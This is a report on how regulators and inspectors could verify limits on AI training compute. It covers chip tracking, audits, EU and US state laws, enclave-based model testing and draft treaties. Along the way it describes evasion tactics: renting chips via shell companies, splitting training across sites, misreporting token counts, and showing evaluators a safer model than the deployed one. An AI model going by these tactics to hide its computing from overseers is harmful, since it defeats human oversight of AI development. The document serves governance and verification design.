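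In one branch of the scenario, a government runs a secret project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, or 0.25 per cent of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. If 98.5 per cent of chips are tracked, 3 million are untracked, six times as many as the project has. The difference may arise because the figures refer to different years, or because most of the untracked chips are spread among owners unconnected to the project. The planners are very confident that no secret project would remain by 2040, because they expect better technology by then, such as lie detectors and privacy-preserving checks on AI. Even without that technology, they think a project of this size would very probably be discovered, but they are less sure.

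These numbers are all assumptions, and nobody has tested whether inspectors could account for 98.5 per cent of anything similar. The IAEA has tracked nuclear material for decades and still cannot rule out undeclared material in dozens of states with little nuclear industry.

Even a small share can provide a large amount of computing power. The equivalent of 500,000 H100s, running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Training the largest models of 2024 took about 4 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 60 to 80 times fewer.

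### Rented chips and scattered training runs

A developer does not need to own or hide chips if it can rent them. A Chinese company could train a model in a Malaysian data centre without moving any chips, and the chips would pass every location check. Renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $43 million. The customer could divide the work among several cloud companies, using a different shell company for each, so that no cloud company saw a suspiciously large order.

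The Department of Commerce introduced new rules on remote access in late 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that they concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that Nvidia plans to apply them worldwide. Enforcing them requires finding out who is behind a rental contract. A cloud company can demand identity documents and trace payments, but it has little reason to look closely at a customer who pays it. An inspector who compared several companies' records could notice that their customers shared an address or a bank account, which no company could see alone.

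Many proposed rules apply only to large sites, so a developer could avoid them by spreading training across smaller ones. If a rule covered sites with more than 10,000 chips, for example, a developer could put 5,000 in each of ten buildings. The definition of "site" is also open to argument. Epoch AI usually treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, but it does not apply a strict limit. That approach is reasonable for a public database, but if a rule used it, a developer could build 15 kilometres apart to avoid having the buildings counted together.

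Training a model across distant sites ordinarily requires very fast connections, but low-communication methods such as DiLoCo make distance much less important. A developer that splits training this way still has to manage more sites, may get a slightly worse model for the same amount of computing, and has more staff and suppliers who might reveal the work. A rule could also count all the chips that one owner controls, or that work on the same model, wherever they are. But inspectors would then have to check many smaller data centres and know who owned and rented the chips.

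### When small hidden capacity does not matter

*AI 2040* responds to much of this by arguing that a verifier can tolerate some hidden chips as long as they remain a small share of the total. The secret project it considers has half a per cent of the computing power that permitted developers use for AI research. If progress depends mainly on computing power, the project will fall ever further behind, and by the time it produces something dangerous, the rest of the world will have much stronger systems to defend itself with.

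The argument works best if permitted development continues. If an agreement stopped all large training runs, the hidden project would only have to reach the level at which everyone else had stopped, and even a small project could do that with enough time.

It could get there sooner as algorithms improved. Suppose permitted developers complete a training run and then stop, and a secret project has half a per cent of their computing. It can repeat the run in the same time once better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed to one two-hundredth:

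| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until the secret project can repeat the run |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 20 |
| 2 times | 7.6 |
| 3 times | 4.8 |

This is why the planners want to slow research on algorithms and let progress come mostly from additional chips, which a secret project cannot copy. However, they also want developers to publish their research, which would let the secret project read about any improvements that still happened.

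A reader who commented on *AI 2040* online objected that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for a superhuman AI, and he wanted restrictions on publishing such research. Another commenter replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing, which would make a breakthrough by a small group unlikely. That figure is hard to verify. A third said secrecy might not help, because if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery and either could use it on hidden chips.

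The argument also fails if the secret project steals a finished model. The project would then need chips only to run the model, and 500,000 H100s could run a great many copies. Tolerating hidden chips therefore requires developers to guard their weights extremely well, including from their own governments.

The purpose of the rule also matters. Half a per cent of the world's computing would probably not be enough to win a race for military or economic power, but it could be more than enough to design a biological weapon if a sufficiently capable model already existed.

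## What regulators and auditors may inspect at AI developers

The leading AI developers are easy to find because they have known offices and products on sale, so what a regulator can learn about them depends mainly on what the law lets it demand. That could be documents, access to the model, staff interviews or entry to the building. Most AI laws in force in late 2026 rely heavily on documents that the developer writes itself.

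### What the EU can demand from model developers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, from AI systems, the products that companies build on them. A chatbot, for example, is a system built on a model that generates its answers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the developer gives an incorrect or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it under *Article 101* up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

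*Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a serious risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and prepare for them.

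These are strong powers, but neither the Act's provisions on models nor the implementing rules give officials a right to enter a developer's premises. A remote connection would satisfy the wording on access to "infrastructure". The rules also refer to infrastructure for hosting the model, which may not include the chips that trained it.

That matters because the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for computing, without an independent technical check. The July 2026 rules give evaluators more to work with, but they do not fully solve the problem. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

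6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

Suppose a developer trained a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. An evaluator with access to the weights can count them, but cannot determine the number of training tokens from the finished model. If the developer claimed to have used only 4 trillion tokens, the estimate would fall to 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Unaltered training logs could expose the lie. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, so a false token count would not necessarily exempt the model from the stricter rules.

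### When EU officials can enter the building

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to add a right of entry for some AI systems. The right has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. Before the amendment, the law firm CMS noted that the AI Office lacked the specific investigative powers the Commission uses against large online platforms.

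Officials of the AI Office can now enter an operator's business premises, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. If the operator obstructs them, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is needed.

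The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection. A company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could pay about €2.7 million a day. Over a 90-day training run, that would come to nearly €250 million, which a developer might accept if it had something valuable enough to hide. Police assistance is therefore an important part of the inspection power.

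*Article 75* in the European Commission's edition of the Act sets out which systems this covers, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include products such as medical devices and systems for critical infrastructure. A leading developer's own chatbot would normally be covered, so officials who suspected a violation involving the chatbot could enter the developer's European offices. They could not rely on the same provision if they suspected only that the developer had broken the rules on models. However, officials may use information from an inspection for any purpose of the Act, so evidence found while investigating a chatbot might also support a case about the model. A court may eventually have to decide the limits on using evidence in this way.

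Geography is a bigger limit on the power, which covers only premises in the EU that belong to the operator. The leading American developers train most of their models in the United States, often in data centres that belong to other companies. An inspector in Dublin or Paris might find contracts, emails and people who know what happened, but probably not the chips used for training.

### Three American state laws

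California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. False statements are illegal, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not give officials the right to test models or enter buildings.

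Regulators therefore rely almost entirely on developers' own reports to check compliance with SB 53. The main exception is the law's protection for employees who report dangers. Employees work inside the company, so they can learn that a published framework is untrue without a warrant. But they are more likely to notice that managers ignored a safety test than that a small team trained an unreported model elsewhere.

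New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The shorter deadline lets the state learn of incidents sooner, but it still depends on developers to recognise and report them.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and goes further by requiring large developers to undergo independent yearly audits from 2028. This is an improvement on self-reporting, given how many violations Norwegian importers left out when they audited themselves. The size of the improvement will depend on what the auditors can see and, as in Gujarat, on who chooses and pays them. A yearly audit should be frequent enough to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but not to catch a training run in progress.

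*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the reports that developers publish about their models to the extra information that states voluntarily give the IAEA. Krawec also considers a closer equivalent of nuclear accounts, a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, but rates the list's feasibility as low because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. That is a serious obstacle between states, but a national legislature could require such a list from every large data centre in its country, which would give inspectors a declaration to check.

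### Two promises from September 2026

On 29 September 2026, leading American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their AI systems function as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to keep their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

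The accord prompts companies that would otherwise mostly check themselves to consider outside audits. But it is voluntary, and a company that disliked an auditor's questions could presumably stop answering them. Its standard is also weak, because a system can work exactly as intended and still be dangerous if its designers intended something reckless.

A week earlier, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of the most capable models before release, which the American accord does not require. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they want qualified outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks, and suggest that UN members consider a new international body that could verify compliance. The call is a political statement and creates no legal duty. The United States and China,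 where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign it, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India.

| Law or arrangement | What an outsider can reach | Right to enter premises | Does compliance rest on self-report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents, answers from the model, weights, source code, hosting infrastructure | None stated | Partly, especially for training |
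| EU AI Act, systems under the AI Office | Documents, the system, source code, staff | Yes, within the EU | Less than for models |
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | No | Yes, apart from whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks, incident reports | No | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer's reports and, from 2028, an independent audit | Depends on the terms of the audit | Until 2028, then partly |
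| US accord, September 2026 | Whatever companies show their auditors | No | Yes, unless auditors get good access |
| 21-country call, September 2026 | "Sufficient access" for outside experts | Not specified | Not if governments adopt it |

### Warrants and closely regulated industries

American law would allow a legislature to send inspectors to AI developers, but it would affect how they got in. The leading case began in September 1975, when a workplace safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; its name had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner asked for a search warrant and, because the inspector had none, refused to let him past the public area.

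In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court agreed with the owner that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, also protects businesses. An inspector therefore generally needs either consent or a warrant. But the Court made an administrative warrant much easier to get than a criminal one. The agency doesn't need evidence that the firm has broken the law, as long as it chose the firm under a neutral enforcement plan. It can also ask a judge for the warrant without telling the firm, so the visit can still be a surprise.

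This fits well with the random inspections supported by the models. A public lottery among large data centres would be the kind of neutral plan the Court had in mind, and it would protect companies from an official who wanted to harass one of them.

Inspectors can enter some closely regulated businesses without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a car junkyard, the Supreme Court set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, surprise inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search. The Court has applied this exception sparingly. When it refused to extend the exception to hotels in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it listed only four industries it had ever accepted: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards.

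AI development probably does not yet qualify as a closely regulated industry, because it has no long history of such regulation. *Patel* considered danger to the public, and a government could argue that AI development poses a clearer danger than hotels do. But a regulator would not need to win that argument, because it could get a warrant within days, usually before a company could remove thousands of chips.

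The more immediate problem is that inspectors cannot get a warrant unless a statute authorizes the inspection. A federal safety inspector can already enter a data centre to check whether the wiring is safe, but she has no authority to ask what the chips are training, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone else that authority. The problem is still easier to solve in the United States than abroad, where American officers need the host government's consent to check on exported chips, which a warrant cannot replace.

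### Resident inspectors at nuclear power stations

Nuclear power shows how much access an ordinary domestic regulator can have. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power stations since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. Anyone running a reactor needs a licence, and licence holders must accept inspection.

The regulations require the operator to give inspectors rent-free office space. Once inspectors have identified themselves and followed the safety and security rules, they must have the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived or is walking around, unless the inspector asks them to. An inspector can therefore enter the control room at three in the morning and see how people work when they aren't expecting an inspection.

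The European Commission can ask for employee-level access to a model, and the NRC's inspectors have something close to employee-level access to the plants they inspect. No AI law provides both kinds of access. A resident inspector at a data centre could watch contractors replace parts, check that nobody had connected a new cable, and look after seals and network taps. Posting two inspectors at each of 50 large sites would take only 100 people, a little over a third of the IAEA's core group of inspectors.

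A resident inspector can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. NRC inspectors had been working at the plant throughout. The operator later paid $28 million and acknowledged that employees had misled the NRC about the state of the equipment. The inspectors had access to almost the entire plant, but they did not look in the right place soon enough and relied partly on what the operator told them.

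An inspector would be easier to mislead in a data centre, because racks look much alike whatever they are computing. A resident inspector who could not read the logs, or test whether they were genuine, could do little more than guard the site.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much she takes on trust. They range from mostly believing what the company tells her to assuming the company might be trying hard to deceive her.

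| Level | Typical access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Questions to the model, written statements, a few interviews | Any deliberate concealment, undisclosed training | $300,000–600,000 | Already in early pilots |
| 2, moderate | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, safety records, wider interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
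| 3, high | Full access to all models and records, continuous monitoring | Rigged monitoring equipment, compromised chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Short-notice visits, hardware tests, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates for the two highest levels depend on significant investment beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

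The fourth level is the closest to an arms-control inspection, and Brundage and colleagues describe its result as "treaty-grade". Auditors would visit sites at short notice, interview staff and offer rewards to whistleblowers who revealed unaccounted-for computing. They would also take some chips apart to look for tampering, which would destroy the chips. Brundage and colleagues wrote that this level appeared infeasible at the time, and that the third was at least very difficult.

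Even late 2027 looks optimistic for the fourth level, because it relies on hardware that can reliably report what it has done. Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that chips in secure casings would not replace older ones at the frontier before 2030. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about timing, and finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. But an auditor could already do the physical parts of the fourth level, which are visiting a site at short notice, counting chips and interviewing engineers, if the company or the law let her in.

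Brundage and colleagues also argue that auditors should examine the whole company, not just one model. A developer can release a carefully tested model while its staff use a more dangerous one internally. An auditor who sees only the released model could truthfully report that it passed every test and still mislead the public. For the same reason, they want audit findings to expire when the model, its safeguards or other important conditions change. At the third level, they would also require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor.

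Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A $5 million annual audit would be about 0.05 per cent of what Colossus 1 cost to build. Companies have more reason to worry about their secrets leaking, especially when an auditor may examine a competitor's model the following month.

### Testing a model without revealing it

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried to reduce that worry. With staff from the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and the AI company Anthropic, it tested a way for an evaluator and a developer to work together without showing each other their secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

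The two sides used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Each side first prepared a made-up version of its secret material in the same format. A researcher wrote the test using the made-up versions, and both sides read and approved the code. Both sides could then check the enclave's signed statement about its software. The model and the test questions were sent to the enclave, in encrypted form, only after that. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

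The procedure took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. At that rate, 300 tests discussed one at a time would take 140 hours, so a regulator would want approval for a whole series of tests at once.

Trask and colleagues ran this trial on stand-ins for private data: the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public set of biology questions. Harack is therefore wrong to describe it as a computation on private data. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it, but no real secrets were at risk. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would often want to hide. Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today, but Trask and colleagues warn that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips might leak information.

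OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial that used real secrets. AVERI, an auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. This trial is much better evidence that the method is practical, but it ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers had to trust Google not to physically attack the machines.

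In another project, OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI let outsiders examine a language model's training data without revealing it, according to *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*. Such checks could help enforce a rule against training on dangerous biological data, for example. But they would apply only to the dataset the developer supplied, and a developer could supply a clean dataset and train on another.

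### Which rules need a visit

Regulators can check compliance with many rules on AI developers without a visit. For example, they can see whether a company has published a safety framework by reading its website. Evaluators need to question a model, preferably with its safeguards removed, to find out whether it helps people make weapons. They can do this remotely, and inspecting the data centre would not show them how the model answers.

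| Rule | Evidence that would settle it | Are premises needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The published text | No |
| Do not release a model with certain dangerous abilities | Tests of the model with and without safeguards | No, if the tested model is the released one |
| Follow the published framework | Decision records, test logs, interviews | Usually not, unless staff hide or destroy records |
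| Protect the weights from theft | Software tests, inspection of locks, staff access and hardware | Partly |
| Keep training below a limit | Chip counts, genuine logs, proof that no other chips took part | Yes |
| Do not keep a forbidden model | Searches, wiped memory, testimony | Yes, and even they may not be enough |

Deep digital access is often better than a site visit. An evaluator with access to a model's weights can run thousands of tests, while an inspector in a server room sees only the hardware. Remote access also costs less and is easier to repeat after each change to the model. For most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act now require, verification would improve most if someone outside the company could test its models and read its internal records. Both can be done without a right of entry.

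Digital access leaves the developer in control of the other end of the connection. The developer could connect evaluators to a safer model than the one customers use, or give them edited logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the tested model with those of the public one, which should catch a simple swap. Evaluators can do this remotely because anyone can use the public model. A model that the company uses only internally is harder to check because there may be no public version to compare it with.

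To check compliance with training limits, a regulator could compare a developer's figures with the records of the cloud company that rented it the chips. Ansari considers such records usable today, because cloud companies already collect them for billing. He also cites software that recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy, although nobody had systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. The comparison is much less useful when the records are not independent of the developer, either because it owns its data centres, as xAI does in Memphis, or because it belongs to the same group as the cloud company, as Google DeepMind does.

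In those cases, someone eventually has to count the chips, check where the cables go and confirm that the logs come from the machines in the building. European officials can do this only at certain companies' premises inside the EU. In the three American states, a developer that reported only half of its training runs could still comply with every document request, and these AI laws would give no state inspector the right to enter its premises and look for the rest.

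## Expert designs for AI inspection and their critics

No AI inspectorate with such powers exists yet, so the case for one depends heavily on the judgement of researchers who have tried to design it. Much of their work builds on a 2023 proposal.

### Training records for inspectors to collect

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips store evidence of their work for an inspector to collect. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory and compute a hash of the copy. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would store the hash where the owner could not alter it. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy.

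A fragment of a model's weights reveals little on its own, so the owner would also keep a transcript of the training, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. The two sides would rerun parts of the training on computers they both trusted, to check that the training described in the transcript had produced the weights on the chip. If it had, the inspector would know what the chip had been training and could check this against the rules. Shavit thought it would be very hard to fake a transcript, but left proving this as an open problem.

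An inspector would still have to examine the chips, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat the protections on its software, though usually only by damaging the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. The inspector would confirm the serial number, read the hashes and look for damage. An owner who didn't want inspectors in the data centre could remove a server's disks and send the rest of the server to a neutral site for inspection.

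Shavit also estimated how many inspectors this would take. He assumed a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ operations. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, about 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

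That figure depends heavily on the amount of computing power in the world and the size of the run. *AI 2040* assumes the equivalent of 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, nearly seven times as much computing power as in Shavit's example. His formula implies that catching the same run would then take about 1,550 inspectors, while catching one ten times as large would take about 155. An inspectorate of ordinary size could therefore police the largest training runs, but would struggle to police runs the size of those in 2024.

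The system also covers only chips that keep the records. Many chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and others were doing unrelated work such as climate modelling. Shavit would exempt some chips until inspectors could reliably recognise large-scale training.

### How four later studies reached their conclusions

Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of methods as high, medium or low in feasibility. A high rating means that engineers basically know how to do it, and a medium rating means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They reviewed the literature and thanked 36 people for discussion or feedback, but the ratings are their own quick estimates, in which they say they have low confidence. Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments everywhere are as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

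Baker and colleagues combined a literature review with their own analysis, then interviewed 18 people from fields including computer security, hardware, machine learning and international relations. They asked the interviewees to point out errors and omissions or to answer narrower technical questions, so the interviews served to check the findings rather than to survey expert opinion.

Harack and 26 co-authors made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but still concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. Ansari, working alone, rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how far engineers had developed them, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view. He did not formally survey experts.

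These studies are less independent than they look. Scher is also one of Harack's co-authors, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Harack and Baker reports. Scher and Thiergart received feedback from Harack and Baker, and Ansari drew on much of the same literature. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
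|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Possible immediately | Currently deployable |
| Registering chips and their owners | High, under 1 year | Near-term |
| Locating chips by signal delay | High, 2–4 years | Near-term, if done in software |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Medium, 1–5 years | Requires research and development |
| Guarantee processor in a secure casing | Medium, 2–5 years | Requires research and development |
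| Limiting the links between chips | Possible with minor changes to existing technology | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it |

Both studies put in-person inspection ahead of more sophisticated methods. Ansari rates six verification mechanisms and considers only in-person inspection fully ready. Scher and Thiergart also rate guarding a data centre's perimeter and exits highly, and think it would take less than two years to set up. These ratings fit the record of Votkinsk and the IAEA. But the ratings measure whether inspectors would know what to do once inside. Scher and Thiergart assume the political will to admit inspectors, and Ansari does not try to predict who would support or oppose each mechanism.

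The two studies differ more on timing. Ansari expects the most important hardware to take six to eight years or more, including about four years for new chips to spread. He worries that this may be too late. His plan relies on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and he thinks this concentration could erode by about 2032 in a bad case or 2036 in a good one. Scher and Thiergart's estimates are shorter, partly because they consider adding equipment to existing chips. A later paper from the same team estimates that this could take one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Early physical access could shorten the wait for better hardware.

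They also disagree about limiting the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising, whereas Ansari cites warnings that such limits may soon be of little use because new training methods need so little communication. The later test on rented machines supports Scher and Thiergart for the methods tested, but it cannot rule out better ones.

### Six layers that may fail together

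Baker and colleagues do not choose a single best method. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully developed:

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Clearest view of what a chip does | Depends on trusted suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chip |
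| Power meters and other sensors | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblowers | Available early, without complex technology | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | May not need the other state's consent | Other governments cannot easily check the evidence |

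Several of the six layers depend on inspection, though it is not a separate layer itself, because somebody has to install the taps and sensors and make sure that nobody bypasses them. Suppose each layer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If all six were independent, the chance that at least one detected it would be 98 per cent. If a state defeated the three technical layers at once by secretly rewiring a building, the remaining three would have an 88 per cent chance.

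Baker and colleagues themselves expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until there is much more research and testing. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Staff in the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed silent for a long time, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on these layers.

### A draft treaty with inspectors on site

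In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned some of these ideas into treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

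The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site. Either side's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. Officials of the coalition's technical body see the training code and data beforehand, and inspectors may not take any data away.

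Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips, register them and move them where necessary, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction, so nobody could report a chip as scrapped and use it elsewhere.

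The 16-chip limit follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Together they cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. But the limit is very hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably also one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

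Inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to the chips, because Scher and colleagues do not trust current hardware to report its own use. Chips that were unsafe to use could stay switched off, and Scher and Thiergart explain how inspectors could confirm this with cameras, visits or measurements of power use. It is much easier to verify that a chip is stacked on a table instead of plugged into a rack, and so cannot train anything, than to verify what a running chip is computing. But keeping the chip off also prevents it from doing useful work.

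The draft is meant to slow research as well as training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 could match one of 3 × 10²⁴ a year earlier, about the size of the run that trained the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They would therefore ban some research on algorithms and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. That is few enough to list, but few governments would welcome foreign officials questioning their leading scientists.

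A joint American and Chinese executive council would oversee the technical body, approve challenge inspections, and appoint and dismiss the director-general. Its proactive decisions would require consensus. If approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, either country could veto an inspection of itself, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates for this by supporting each country's independent efforts to verify compliance.

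The AI Futures Project's Plan A is less restrictive than the MIRI draft and can tolerate small hidden projects, because permitted developers would keep moving ahead of them. The MIRI draft would stop those developers, which is one reason it would track even small groups of chips. One objection from Plan A's online critics is that officials who watch a rival's laboratories also learn about the rival's discoveries. This objection applies to the MIRI draft too.

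### A new agency and its staff

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the Uppsala group that analysed past treaties, also propose a new agency, organised like the OPCW and using methods modelled on those of the network that detects nuclear tests. It would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that companies shared voluntarily. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would visit others when the data looked suspicious or a member requested it.

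Its most original feature is an automatic challenge inspection. An anomaly in the data would trigger the visit, so no government would have to accuse another. The need to make that accusation has kept members of the Chemical Weapons Convention from ever requesting a challenge inspection. However, governments would have to agree on the trigger beforehand, and a low threshold could send inspectors to hundreds of compliant factories.

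Staffing an AI inspectorate would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years and already loses experienced people as a result. Paying Shavit's 232 inspectors $1 million each would cost $232 million a year, about as much as the 2026 budget of the American export-control agency, but only 2.5 per cent of the cost of building xAI's Colossus 1. Most of the staff could be technicians, because counting chips and checking seals does not require the ability to design a model.

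An AI inspectorate would also have to keep updating its methods. The OPCW still largely uses procedures from 1997 because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI has a cycle of change of 6 to 24 months. A treaty that specified tests could be outdated before enough countries had ratified it. The MIRI draft lets its director-general change some thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it.

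The Uppsala proposal came out of a two-day event in April 2026 with about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students. No treaty in the group's examples has used automatic triggers for challenge inspections, so the proposal's historical data can't show whether such triggers would work.

### The request from AI companies' staff

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published an open letter to the US government, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). As SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, they worried mainly that companies were automating AI research and that progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results.

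The letter's signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the government to support an international effort to develop them. They wanted the tools to be ready before anyone needed them, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*. They did not call for an immediate pause.

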